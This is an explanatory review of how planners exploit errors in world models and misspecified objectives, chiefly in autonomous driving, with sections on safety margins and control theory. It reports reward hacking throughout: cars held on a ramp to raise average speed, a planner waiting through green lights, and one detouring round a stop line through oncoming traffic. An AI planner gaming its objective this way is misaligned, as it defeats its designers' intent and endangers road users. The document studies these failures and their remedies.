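*HaM-World* also gives some evidence that a more accurate model helps a planner choose better actions. Two world models scored the same 64 action sequences from each of 600 starting points. The more accurate model ranked the truly best sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, an older model. On average, its first choice fell short of the best sequence by about half as much. It still picked the wrong sequence two times out of three, and it took about three times as long to plan.

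### Plans that work only in the model

Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, trained a model of a simulated robot arm that pushes a block to a target. The model located the block to within a centimetre, both at the current step and one step ahead, but the planner failed every attempt at horizons of 3, 6 and 16 steps. In separate tests, its success rate stayed at about 7%, roughly the share of episodes in which the block starts close to its target. Better training data made no difference, even when it came from a scripted controller that completed the task a third of the time.

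Wang concludes that the planner exploited the model by searching the whole range of possible actions and finding ones that the model wrongly predicted would reach the target. This is plausible, but Wang inferred it from accurate predictions combined with failed plans. Errors that build up over several steps would produce the same result, even if the search did not favor them.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues saw this exploitation directly when they inspected the plans in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021). They trained models of five simulated machines on recorded movements. One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In some of the plans, the ball passed straight through the top of the cup because the learned model did not enforce the collision, as the simulator would have. For a humanoid body, the planner found a sequence of movements that made the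 body float in mid-air.

The ball-in-cup planner still solved its task, with slightly less reward than a planner that used the true simulator, but the humanoid planner failed with every kind of model the team tried. An impossible plan therefore doesn't always make the planner fail. Whether it does may depend on how much of the plan the machine has to carry out before the error shows.

Both examples came from ensembles, a standard remedy for model exploitation. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predicted rewards the planner averages. If one model wrongly predicts that the ball can pass through the cup, averaging should reduce the effect of that error. Ensembles generally helped, doubling the reward on the ball-in-cup task for one type of model and raising it by up to 20% on the other tasks. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of models.

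This remedy works less well when the models share errors. In the clearance example, five models with fully independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the average from 0.2 m to 0.09 m, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 unsafe plans passes would be about 1 in 90,000. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, the standard deviation falls only to 0.155 m, and the chance is 46%. Shared errors are likely because the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same recordings. If those recordings contain few hard contacts between ball and cup, every member has to extrapolate to predict such contacts.

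A stricter remedy than averaging the models' forecasts is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score wherever the forecasts disagree, so that the planner avoids those places. Wang tried this on the pushing task with five models, and success stayed at about 7%. The penalty is zero wherever the models all make the same mistake, and a strong search will tend to end up in those places.

The penalty also has a drawback when it works, because an unfamiliar plan may be the safe one. If a fallen tree blocks a car's lane, the car has to do something unusual, and a large penalty could lead the planner to choose a familiar manoeuvre that no longer suits the road conditions. Remedies inside the planner all rely on some estimate of the model's errors, which is one reason designers add separate safety filters, discussed in a later section.

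### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Building a more accurate model helps only if the model is more accurate where it matters for planning. Lutter and colleagues found that training their models to predict several steps ahead improved planning, and that three to five steps worked best. Longer training sequences reduced the prediction error further, but they also reduced the reward on two of the tasks.

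Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied this by taking a perfect model of a small world and adding noise to chosen parts of its state. The world is a grid of 64 squares where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing its state matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, including a coloured light and wandering objects. The researchers gave every model to the same planner, which tried all 256 sequences of four moves.

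Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with its errors in irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, the same as the perfect model, while the one with most of its errors in relevant numbers succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers.

The strength of that second correlation is partly built in, because the planner's scores used only the six relevant numbers. The experiment still shows how misleading total error can be. For example, a driving model could lower its average error by predicting buildings and parked cars more precisely while misplacing an oncoming van as often as before.

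Relevance also depends on the task. When the researchers made the colour of the light decide which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. They also report that deeper search made relevant errors more damaging, and that models trained on data were systematically wrong about rare events that decide the outcome. For a car, such an event might be a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

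Their measure is hard to use outside a toy world, though. They knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the world. When they tried to estimate which ones mattered using a learned model, as an engineer would have to, they considered the result negative.

### When the least accurate model planned best

A small navigation task produced a more surprising result. LeWorldModel is a world model that learns from images and predicts them in compressed form. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt it for TwoRoom, a simulated arena where a dot must reach a given position, sometimes through a door into the other room. The paper compared three trained models: an early version with faults in its data handling, the original team's release, and a corrected version. Prediction error in the table is relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, and lower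 is better.

| Model | One-step prediction error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original team's version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

For near goals, 25 frames ahead in a recording, the models that predicted better also planned better. For far goals, 100 frames ahead, the least accurate model planned best by a wide margin. The two more accurate models kept overshooting. When Singh allowed only 50 steps, they finished, on average, farther from the far goals than a dot that moved at random.

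Both versions still missed most far goals when they had more chances to replan. The planner carried out 25 steps of each plan before making a new one, so raising the limit from 50 steps to 150 allowed six rounds of planning instead of two. The share of far goals reached rose from 12% to 14% for the original team's version and from 20% to 26% for the corrected version.

Singh suggested that accurate models may produce sharper differences between scores, which push the search towards extreme actions, but did not test this. The comparison has clear weaknesses because each model comes from a single training run, each percentage is based on 50 attempts, and the early version received one past frame as input while the others received three.

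A follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), traced the failure to a different part of the planner. The corrected model's forecasts were good enough for a planner that never searched more than 25 steps ahead. Even at 75 steps, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

The problem was the score that the planner tried to minimize, which measured the difference between compressed versions of the goal image and the image the planner expected at the end of a plan. In an arena roughly 192 units across, this difference grew with the dot's distance from the goal up to about 80 units, hardly changed from there to about 120 units, and then began to shrink. When the dot started far from the goal, the planner could therefore improve its score by moving the dot farther away.

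Singh then replaced only the score, leaving the trained model unchanged. One new score extracted the dot's position from the compressed image and measured its straight-line distance to the goal. This raised the corrected model's success on far goals from 26% to 88%. Another score, from a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images, raised success to 98%. The network did better even though it tracked straight-line distance less accurately, apparently because it gave worse scores to positions on the far side of the wall.

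The first study is weak evidence that accurate models plan badly. With a sound objective, the most accurate model reached more far goals than any of the three models had under the old score. Singh also claims that success on far goals fell as prediction accuracy rose with that score, but the published figures don't support this, since the model with middling accuracy planned worst. How the early version would perform with the new scores is unknown, because the published results cover only the other two models. All of these results come from one very simple environment.

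Model error mattered again once the score was fixed. On the original team's less accurate model, the straight-line score raised success from 14% to 70%, but success with the learned score was only 34%. The network had learned from real images, whereas the planner used it on predicted ones. This made the network's estimates only 3% worse with the corrected model, but 74% worse with the original team's model. Singh cut the latter gap to 11% by retraining the network on predicted images as well, and the 34% success rate was measured after that retraining. Singh's explanation is that the straight-line score uses a simple linear formula, which goes wrong more gradually than a neural network when the predicted images stop looking like real ones.

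## How a stronger planner exploits an incomplete objective

The planner in Singh's arena went wrong because of its score, even though its world model was reasonably accurate. Unlike a planner that exploits errors in its model, a planner that exploits its objective gets the outcome it predicted, though its designers did not expect it. Better forecasts don't fix this problem, and they can make it worse by helping the planner find plans that score well without doing what the designers intended.

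### Holding a car on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether this failure grows with capability. They trained planners by reinforcement learning on a proxy objective, then scored them on a "true" objective not used in training.

In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a ramp. Most follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule from the section on driving failures, while the planner sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, which seems like nearly the same goal.

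Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the average commute got longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

Both can happen in an invented example with 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges at 60 km/h and the others slow from 100 km/h to 90, the average speed is 89 km/h. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 95. Over 10 km, holding it back saves the other drivers 40 seconds each, or 13 minutes in total. If its own passenger is delayed by more than that, the group loses time overall. The average stays at 95 km/h however long the car waits, while its passenger's commute can grow without limit.

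Beyond a certain network size, behaviour changed abruptly, with the proxy score jumping and the true score dropping. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A likely reason is that merging and stopping have no useful halfway point, so a network that learns that stopping raises the proxy score will switch completely. Tests on smaller planners would then give little warning of the change.

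### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed objectives of three kinds. An objective has the wrong weights if it includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. The progress weight α in Waymo's scaling study is one such weight. An objective has the wrong quantity if it measures a substitute for what the designers want, such as speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing only in some places or at some times. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on its motorways may push traffic onto local streets.

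The researchers varied the size of the networks by a factor of at least 100, with these results:

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy objective | Kind | Did the true score fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
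| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic policy | Health cost too small | Weights | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Video game | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Weights | No |
| Video game | Survival without shooting instead of points | Quantity | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Quantity | Yes, but not abruptly |

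The true score fell in five of nine cases, and abruptly in four of those. The researchers chose these flaws deliberately, so the proportion isn't an estimate of how often real objectives fail.

Researchers also choose which objective to treat as the true one. In the insulin case, larger networks protected the patient better from dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judged the result from the position of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same simulator but treats health as the true objective and cost as the flawed proxy.

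Greater capability did no harm where both objectives called for the same skill. In the video game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, lasted longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points under the true objective too. (Some of the agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game ran on.)

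Network size is only one form of capability, so the team tried three others. In the traffic simulation, rounding the planner's accelerations to finer steps hardly changed the proxy score but lowered the true score. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the planner better information but slightly lowered its true score. In the video game whose objective penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. This objective had looked harmless when only network size varied, so an objective that seems safe under one kind of capability increase can still fail under another.

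Designers can't rule out this exploitation by choosing a proxy that correlates well with what they want. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy score and the true score were positively correlated, even for fully trained planners, and the planners still exploited the difference between them.

The team also tried to detect the failures automatically by measuring how far a planner's actions differed from those of a trusted one. They graded each detector by how often it ranked a bad planner as more suspicious than an acceptable one; random guessing would score 50%. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task. On the ramp task with the speed objective, the best detector scored 71%.

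### The price of a crash

A wrong weight matters most when it sets the cost of a collision. Suppose the car waiting to turn left earns one point per minute saved and loses 1,000 points for a collision. Its forecasts are perfect, and it has three possible plans, again with invented numbers:

| Plan | Minutes saved | Chance of collision | Score with a penalty of 1,000 | Score with a penalty of 100,000 |
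|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.001 | **−0.1** |
| Creep forward, then turn behind the van | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 | −0.8 |
| Turn in front of the van | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | **0.3** | −19.5 |

With the smaller penalty, a basic planner that considers only the first two plans chooses to creep forward. A better planner also finds the third plan and chooses it, which makes a collision 20 times as likely. Even with every planner working as designed, a fleet making 1,000 such turns a day would have a collision about every five days.

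A penalty of 100,000 makes the car wait, but no finite penalty rules out all dangerous plans, because the planner will accept an extra collision probability p whenever the minutes saved are worth more than p times the penalty. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because every plan carries some chance of a crash and would therefore score minus infinity.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how published objectives handled this tradeoff. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could do the necessary calculations for nine. Their simplest test compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine objectives scored the crash higher.

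For a stricter test, they worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. If p is now the chance that a trip succeeds, this happens when

score for parking = p × score for a successful trip + (1 − p) × score for a crash halfway.

The distance driven per collision is then (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of the trip. For example, if parking scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 100 and a crash scores −950, then p ÷ (1 − p) is 9.5 and the distance per collision is 100 km. Under that objective, a car that crashes every 150 km scores higher than one that stays parked.

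None of the nine objectives required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (These were research projects, and one was for a racing video game, which nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained planner crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty, reinforcement learning may settle on not moving at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a planner that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. The second suggestion shows why better planners need stricter objectives. A penalty that suits an untrained planner can be far too small for a skilled one, which has better ways to profit from risk.

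They also suggest measuring everything in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If we assume a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving 30 seconds is worth 17 cents, which would justify a 1 in 70 million chance of a death. The planner still trades safety for time, but it does so using a value that a government has published and that people can dispute.

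Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted their objectives by trial and error until the planner drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final planner for longer, and so optimise the objective further than they did when testing it.

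### Exploits in recent driving planners

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found such an exploit when they retrained an established planner called Roach, which sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Its objective rewarded the car at every moment for matching a speed set by hand-written rules, and at a red light that speed is zero. In the simulator, lights stayed red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waited through the green could soon earn easy reward again by standing still at the red. In many training runs the planner eventually stopped doing this, but the finished planners still approached green lights unusually slowly, presumably to catch the next red.

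In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in traffic that the planners controlled, and penalised any car that crossed a stop line at a red light. The penalty had the wrong scope because the stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, and one planner learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane.

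The team found this by inspecting 110 red-light violations by hand. About 16% were deliberate-looking detours of this kind. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. The benchmark counts this as a violation, but the training objective did not.

On one set of routes, the more capable of the team's two planners completed 84% of the distance, compared with 56% for the other, and left the road much less often, but its rate of red-light violations was nearly twice as high. This fits the pattern that Pan and colleagues found, although the team inspected only the more capable planner's violations and most of those were not exploits. Gigaflow, an earlier planner, is a counterexample. It had about ten times as many parameters and, as far as the team could tell, a very similar penalty, yet it hardly ever ran red lights, and the team could not explain why.

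The same planner often drove through stop signs. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team included no penalty for not stopping. Of the 117 violations the team watched, 62% involved no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to, and 14% created a dangerous situation.

Numerical checks can catch some exploits without anyone watching recordings. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated road users whose speed and caution a researcher can adjust. An early version scored six times as high as the main version on a measure of speed control, but checks on physical plausibility showed that 76% of its vehicles had stalled. Such a check works only if someone thinks of it in advance.

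An objective can also cover too short a time. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports on a planner that was rewarded for each planned path, but its training did not update the car's position after the car followed part of that path. A small sideways error barely lowers the reward for one plan, but in closed loop the car repeats the error every time it replans. The planner succeeded in 78.1% of test events, compared with 82.2% for the released model it came from. Updating the car's own motion during training raised the success rate to 95.2%.

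Commercial systems may have related problems. Waymo has said that its software wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards (see the section on harder roads).

### Adding terms and hard constraints

The obvious repair is to add what is missing from the objective. In *PerlAD* (2026), a planner trained on a distance reward alone drove poorly in closed loop. The full objective adds terms for collisions, lane-keeping and progress. Rowe and colleagues, whose planner learned by driving among copies of itself, include a small penalty for every time step to discourage stalling. Sisask and colleagues propose penalising any car that drives through a junction on red, whichever lane it uses, but they haven't tested this. They also have no general way to calculate whether a car yielded properly, so they cannot yet write a reward for it.

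Jaeger and colleagues removed terms instead. At each step, their objective gives

reward = share of the route just completed × soft penalties − terminal penalty.

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car can earn nothing more. The car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, and it earns none while waiting at a light.

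This objective also made better use of computing power. When the team quadrupled the driving experience behind each training update, Roach's driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, while the score with the simple objective rose from 21 to 38. With 300 million training samples, the simple objective's score reached 64. Roach's score collapsed because training got stuck at a poor solution in which the car didn't drive at all on many routes, not because a stronger planner exploited its objective.

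The final planner hit other vehicles about 85% less often than Roach, but it was also trained on 30 times as much data. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, had half as many of these collisions as the final planner, helped by advance information about the test scenarios that no real car would have.

A collision ends the drive but subtracts only one point, so a car that crashes halfway keeps about 49 points, while a parked car gets none. The objective therefore fails Knox and colleagues' simplest test. A crash near the end of the route loses the car almost no points. This may do little harm in training, because the objective doesn't directly reward arriving sooner, so the car gains little by taking risks. But the objective would be a poor way to decide whether a car is safe enough to deploy.

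Later projects use similar designs. *CLEAR* (2026) has nearly the same formula, and *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) sets the whole planning reward to zero in its second training stage if a path fails a check for collisions or for staying within the drivable area. A rule like this prevents the planner from accepting a predicted collision to make progress. But it corrects only the relative weights of the terms in the objective, and the planner in Tartu would have driven around its stop line even if the penalty for crossing it had been infinite.

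Designers can also rank objectives, so that the planner compares plans on collisions first and considers progress only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when the first comparison is between probabilities, so a strict ranking would make the car wait for tiny reductions in risk. To be workable, the ranking has to treat small differences as equal, so designers must again judge how much risk is acceptable. Jaeger and colleagues note that the terminal penalty can rank infractions, and they set it to one point for collisions and red lights and zero for everything else. But their comparison with Roach changes the whole objective at once, so it doesn't show whether the ranking helped.

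### Learning the objective from feedback

People can often recognise bad driving even when they can't write a formula for it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) starts with a motorway objective that ignores lane changes. A simulated user marks any stretch of driving with more than two lane changes in five steps, and a network learns to penalise similar behaviour. The paper reports that this corrected the objective.

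Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied a related method to the ramp problem, keeping the flawed speed objective and adding a learned correction. In each round, they trained a planner on the current objective and compared its drives with those of a reference planner that imitated human driving. Where the speed objective ranked a pair of drives wrongly, they favoured lowering the score of the worse drive over raising that of the better one. This targets plans that the speed objective overrates, which are the ones a strong planner will find.

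The repaired objective produced better traffic flow than the reference planner did, but on this task the method only matched the best alternative, which learned an objective from scratch. The preferences also came from simulated judges rather than people. These judges applied the true objective with some random error, so their preferences always took account of what mattered. A person who watches only the motorway might well prefer the drive in which nobody merges.

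Human ratings can also become a proxy that planners exploit. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in a score based on human-rated paths. The score checks the planned path only at three and five seconds, so deviations between those times go unpenalized. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths, so a planner can learn to aim for whichever is easiest to match. For training, the researchers checked the path at every second up to five and combined the ratings with fixed weights.

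Another option is to train a model to score driving and include its scores in the reward. In *DriveReward* (2026), adding such scores to a rule-based objective improved safety across several planners but made driving slightly less efficient.

A learned objective may also be reliable only up to roughly the amount of optimisation its designers used while building it. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained planners for longer on their repaired objectives, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic simulation but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation.

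## Safety margins: what better planning can be spent on

A better planner can let a car keep a larger safety margin at the same speed, or drive faster with the same margin. Which one happens depends on the planner's objective. If the objective rewards progress and rules out only predicted collisions, the car will drive faster, because unused braking distance isn't rewarded.

### Forty metres of clear road

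Suppose a car can see 40 m of clear road, and something may be standing still just beyond. The car brakes at 6 m/s², but only after a delay in which the software detects the obstacle, plans a stop and sends the command. To stop, it needs a distance of

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

With a delay of 1.0 s, the highest speed that allows a stop within 40 m is 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). If a better planner cuts the delay to 0.5 s, the limit rises to 19.1 m/s (69 km/h).

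If the obstacle is 5 m nearer than predicted, the old car at 16.7 m/s and the improved car at 19.1 m/s both hit it at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Each car needs 40 m to stop, so 5 m before that point it is still moving at √(2 × 6 × 5) m/s. The improved car arrives sooner but is no safer. If it stays at 16.7 m/s, it stops in 31.6 m, 3.4 m short of the obstacle.

The operator can also split the improvement between speed and safety margin. At 17.7 m/s, the improved car is still faster than the old one, and it stops in 35 m. The table shows how three separate errors affect each choice.

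| Planner and speed | Obstacle 5 m nearer | Brakes manage only 5 m/s² | Delay is really 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner, 16.7 m/s | hits at 7.7 m/s | hits at 6.8 m/s | does not apply |
| New planner, 19.1 m/s | hits at 7.7 m/s | hits at 7.8 m/s | hits at 6.8 m/s |
| New planner, 17.7 m/s | just stops | hits at 1.5 m/s | stops 1.5 m short |
| New planner, 16.7 m/s | stops 3.4 m short | stops 3.7 m short | stops 5.0 m short |

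On a slippery road, the car that used its whole improvement to drive faster does worse than the old one. It needs its brakes for 30 of the 40 metres, while the old car needs them for 23, so weaker braking adds more to its stopping distance.

The last column shows what happens if engineers overrate the improvement, for example because the delay was 0.5 s in tests but is 0.7 s on a crowded street, where the software has more to process. A delay of 0.7 s is still much better than 1.0 s and would justify a speed of 18.1 m/s. But at 19.1 m/s the car hits an obstacle that is exactly where the planner predicted, and the old car would have stopped for it. If the obstacle is also 5 m nearer, the car hits it at 10.3 m/s (37 km/h), compared with 7.7 m/s for the old car. Underrating the improvement would have added a few seconds per kilometre to the journey.

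Sometimes a planner gets no useful warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes a nine-year-old who darted into the street outside a Santa Monica school during morning drop-off. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked hard but couldn't stop in time, and the child escaped serious injury. With the braking and the 0.5 s delay assumed above, a car needs 8.6 m to stop from 17 mph and 3.9 m from 10 mph. If a child appears 6 m ahead, only the lower speed avoids a collision, however well the planner predicts the movements of people it can see.

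### The 2020 estimate

How many crashes better perception would prevent depends on how much risk the car takes with it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, tried to estimate this in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes in which someone called emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing. They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with sensors that never failed, but made the same decisions about risk as people do.

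The researchers assumed that such cars would prevent crashes caused only by sensing and perceiving errors (23% of the total) and crashes involving a driver who was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep (another 10%), which together make up about a third. The rest might still happen unless designers made the cars put safety before speed and convenience. Planning and deciding errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

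Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected the same day. In Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020), the group says the study wrongly assumed that automated cars could prevent only crashes due to perception errors and incapacitation, and offers a figure of 72% instead. But IIHS had said that avoiding the other crashes depends on how companies program their cars. So the two sides actually disagree about whether companies will choose caution when passengers want to arrive sooner.

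The estimate of a third may also be too low, even for cars that take human risks. If a driver was speeding and also noticed a hazard late, the 23% excludes the crash, although earlier detection might have prevented it. However, the assumption of perfect sensors makes the estimate too high. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, in driving up to March 2026. If that comparison is sound (the section on harder roads discusses such records), its cars must be avoiding many crashes that IIHS would attribute to human choices about risk.

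### More assertive robotaxis

Those choices can change with a software update, and a single number may control them, as α did in Waymo's scaling study. By December 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed Waymo's cars driving less timidly. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. It also lists illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and rolling through stop signs. Waymo confirmed that it had adjusted the software to make the cars drive assertively, and its product director Chris Ludwick said overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

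The company also had a commercial reason. In Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans*, Waymo calls the changes "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". It also points out that traffic rules can conflict. When a delivery van blocks the lane, a driver may neither cross the double yellow line nor hold up the traffic behind. Human drivers usually edge over the line, and Waymo's cars now do too.

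This is evidence that Waymo used some of its cars' skill to get through traffic faster, but only weak evidence that the cars became less safe. Some of the examples are second-hand. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), one resident repeats a friend's account of a car that failed to stop fully at an intersection. A car that passes a van more closely may also measure the van's position more accurately than it used to, so the chance of contact may not have risen. To find out, researchers would need clearances and crash rates from before and after the change. Waymo's 82% figure can't show a difference because it combines driving from both periods.

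### When caution causes harm

Waymo is right that timid driving has risks. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there protects nobody and uses up the safety margin of the driver behind. Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 16.7 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.0 s to react and can brake at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of 16.7 m if the robotaxi also brakes at 6 m/s², but only 1.5 m if it brakes at 2 m/s².

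Sudden braking also hurts people inside the car. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises federal workplace-injury data that TechCrunch obtained in September 2026. During 2025, test drivers riding in Waymo and Zoox vehicles suffered dozens of injuries, including sprains and whiplash. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the cars were often reacting to debris that didn't exist. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that some test drivers needed months off work. The data are incomplete because companies don't have to report every injury, and an injury rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven. The data also come from testing, where engineers expect to find faults.

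Even a gentle stop can leave a car in the wrong place. CBS News' *Riders share views on Waymo safety after viral incident videos* describes a Waymo that stopped in oncoming traffic in Arizona and another that stopped near railway tracks in Austin as a train approached. Waymo said the Austin car was empty and made a controlled stop more than 2.5 m from the tracks. A lawyer interviewed by CBS News doubted that distance. Waymo temporarily restricted travel through similar crossings.

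Much of this harm comes from bad forecasts, and a better planner can reduce it without reducing safety margins. A car that no longer brakes for phantom debris, or that detects a real obstacle early enough to brake gently, will look more assertive and also be safer. An increase in average speed could therefore mean either that a company has improved its forecasts or that it has accepted smaller gaps.

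### Whose margin shrinks

Tighter gaps also affect people who never chose to ride in the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that minimises a weighted sum of risk and lost travel efficiency. An "egoistic" version counts only the risk to the car itself, while a "collective" version averages that with the risk to other road users, who may be more vulnerable in a collision or less sure of what the car will do next.

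At a simulated T-junction much like the left turn in front of the van, the egoistic planner turned before the other vehicle arrived, and the collective one waited. In a merging test, the researchers varied how well other drivers could predict the collective planner's car. When those drivers could predict it well, the car accelerated into a narrow gap. When they were less certain, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. This planner therefore uses lower uncertainty to travel faster, as its objective specifies.

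Across 683 scenarios, the collective planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself than the egoistic one, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These figures are estimates from the same risk formula that the planner was minimising, not counts of collisions. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

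### Stability margins

Control engineers were studying a similar tradeoff long before driverless cars. They worry about machines that overcorrect. For example, a car that drifts left may steer right too strongly or too late, swing past the centre of the lane, and have to steer back even harder. If each swing is bigger than the last, the system is unstable.

Two measures show how close a system is to instability. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the machine's response to a command can be than the designers assumed before the system becomes unstable. An ageing motor or a heavier load might change this response. The phase margin is how much extra lag the system can tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360° is one full swing. If a swing takes one second, a phase margin of 60° allows about 0.17 s of extra delay.

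The best-known optimal controller is the linear-quadratic regulator. It applies to machines whose motion follows linear equations, and it minimises a running total of squared errors plus squared control effort. If it can measure the full state, meaning every position and speed that matters, it has guaranteed margins. The system stays stable if its response is anywhere from half as strong as assumed to arbitrarily strong, and its phase margin is at least 60°. (These guarantees are for a controller that acts continuously. A digital one approaches them as its time step shrinks.)

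Real machines rarely measure the full state. A car may measure its position and infer its sideways speed with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings with a model of how the car moves. Joining this filter to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for noisy measurements if the model is exactly right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this controller has no guaranteed margins, although engineers had hoped it would.

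Doyle proved this with one small example, a system with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let q be the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ the strength of random disturbances relative to sensor noise. Let m be the true strength of the response to commands, which the filter assumes is 1. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

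So m must stay below 1 + 1 ÷ (d × f). As q and σ grow, this limit gets closer and closer to 1:

| q and σ | Largest excess in the response before instability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

A large q specifies tighter control, so in this example better performance under the assumed model directly reduces the margin. The filter contributes to this because it predicts the effect of each command from the assumed strength of the response. If the true response is stronger, the filter's estimate is wrong just when the controller is acting, and the next correction is based on that estimate.

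A planner that learns by trial and error can reproduce the same fragility. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used a digital version of Doyle's example for which the optimal controller becomes unstable if the response is 0.07% too strong. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning to search for a controller, starting from 30,000 random settings and adjusting each one step by step to raise its reward. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly from the equations of motion, whereas a normal learner would estimate it from many simulated runs. The best controller they found performed about 8% worse than the optimum and tolerated an excess of 1.1%, which made it somewhat more robust but still far too fragile for a real machine.

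They then randomly varied the strength of the response by up to 40% during training, which increased both the margin and the cost. Adding stronger random disturbances instead would have reduced the margin in this example. Adding randomness to a planner's training therefore helps only if it resembles the error the planner will face.

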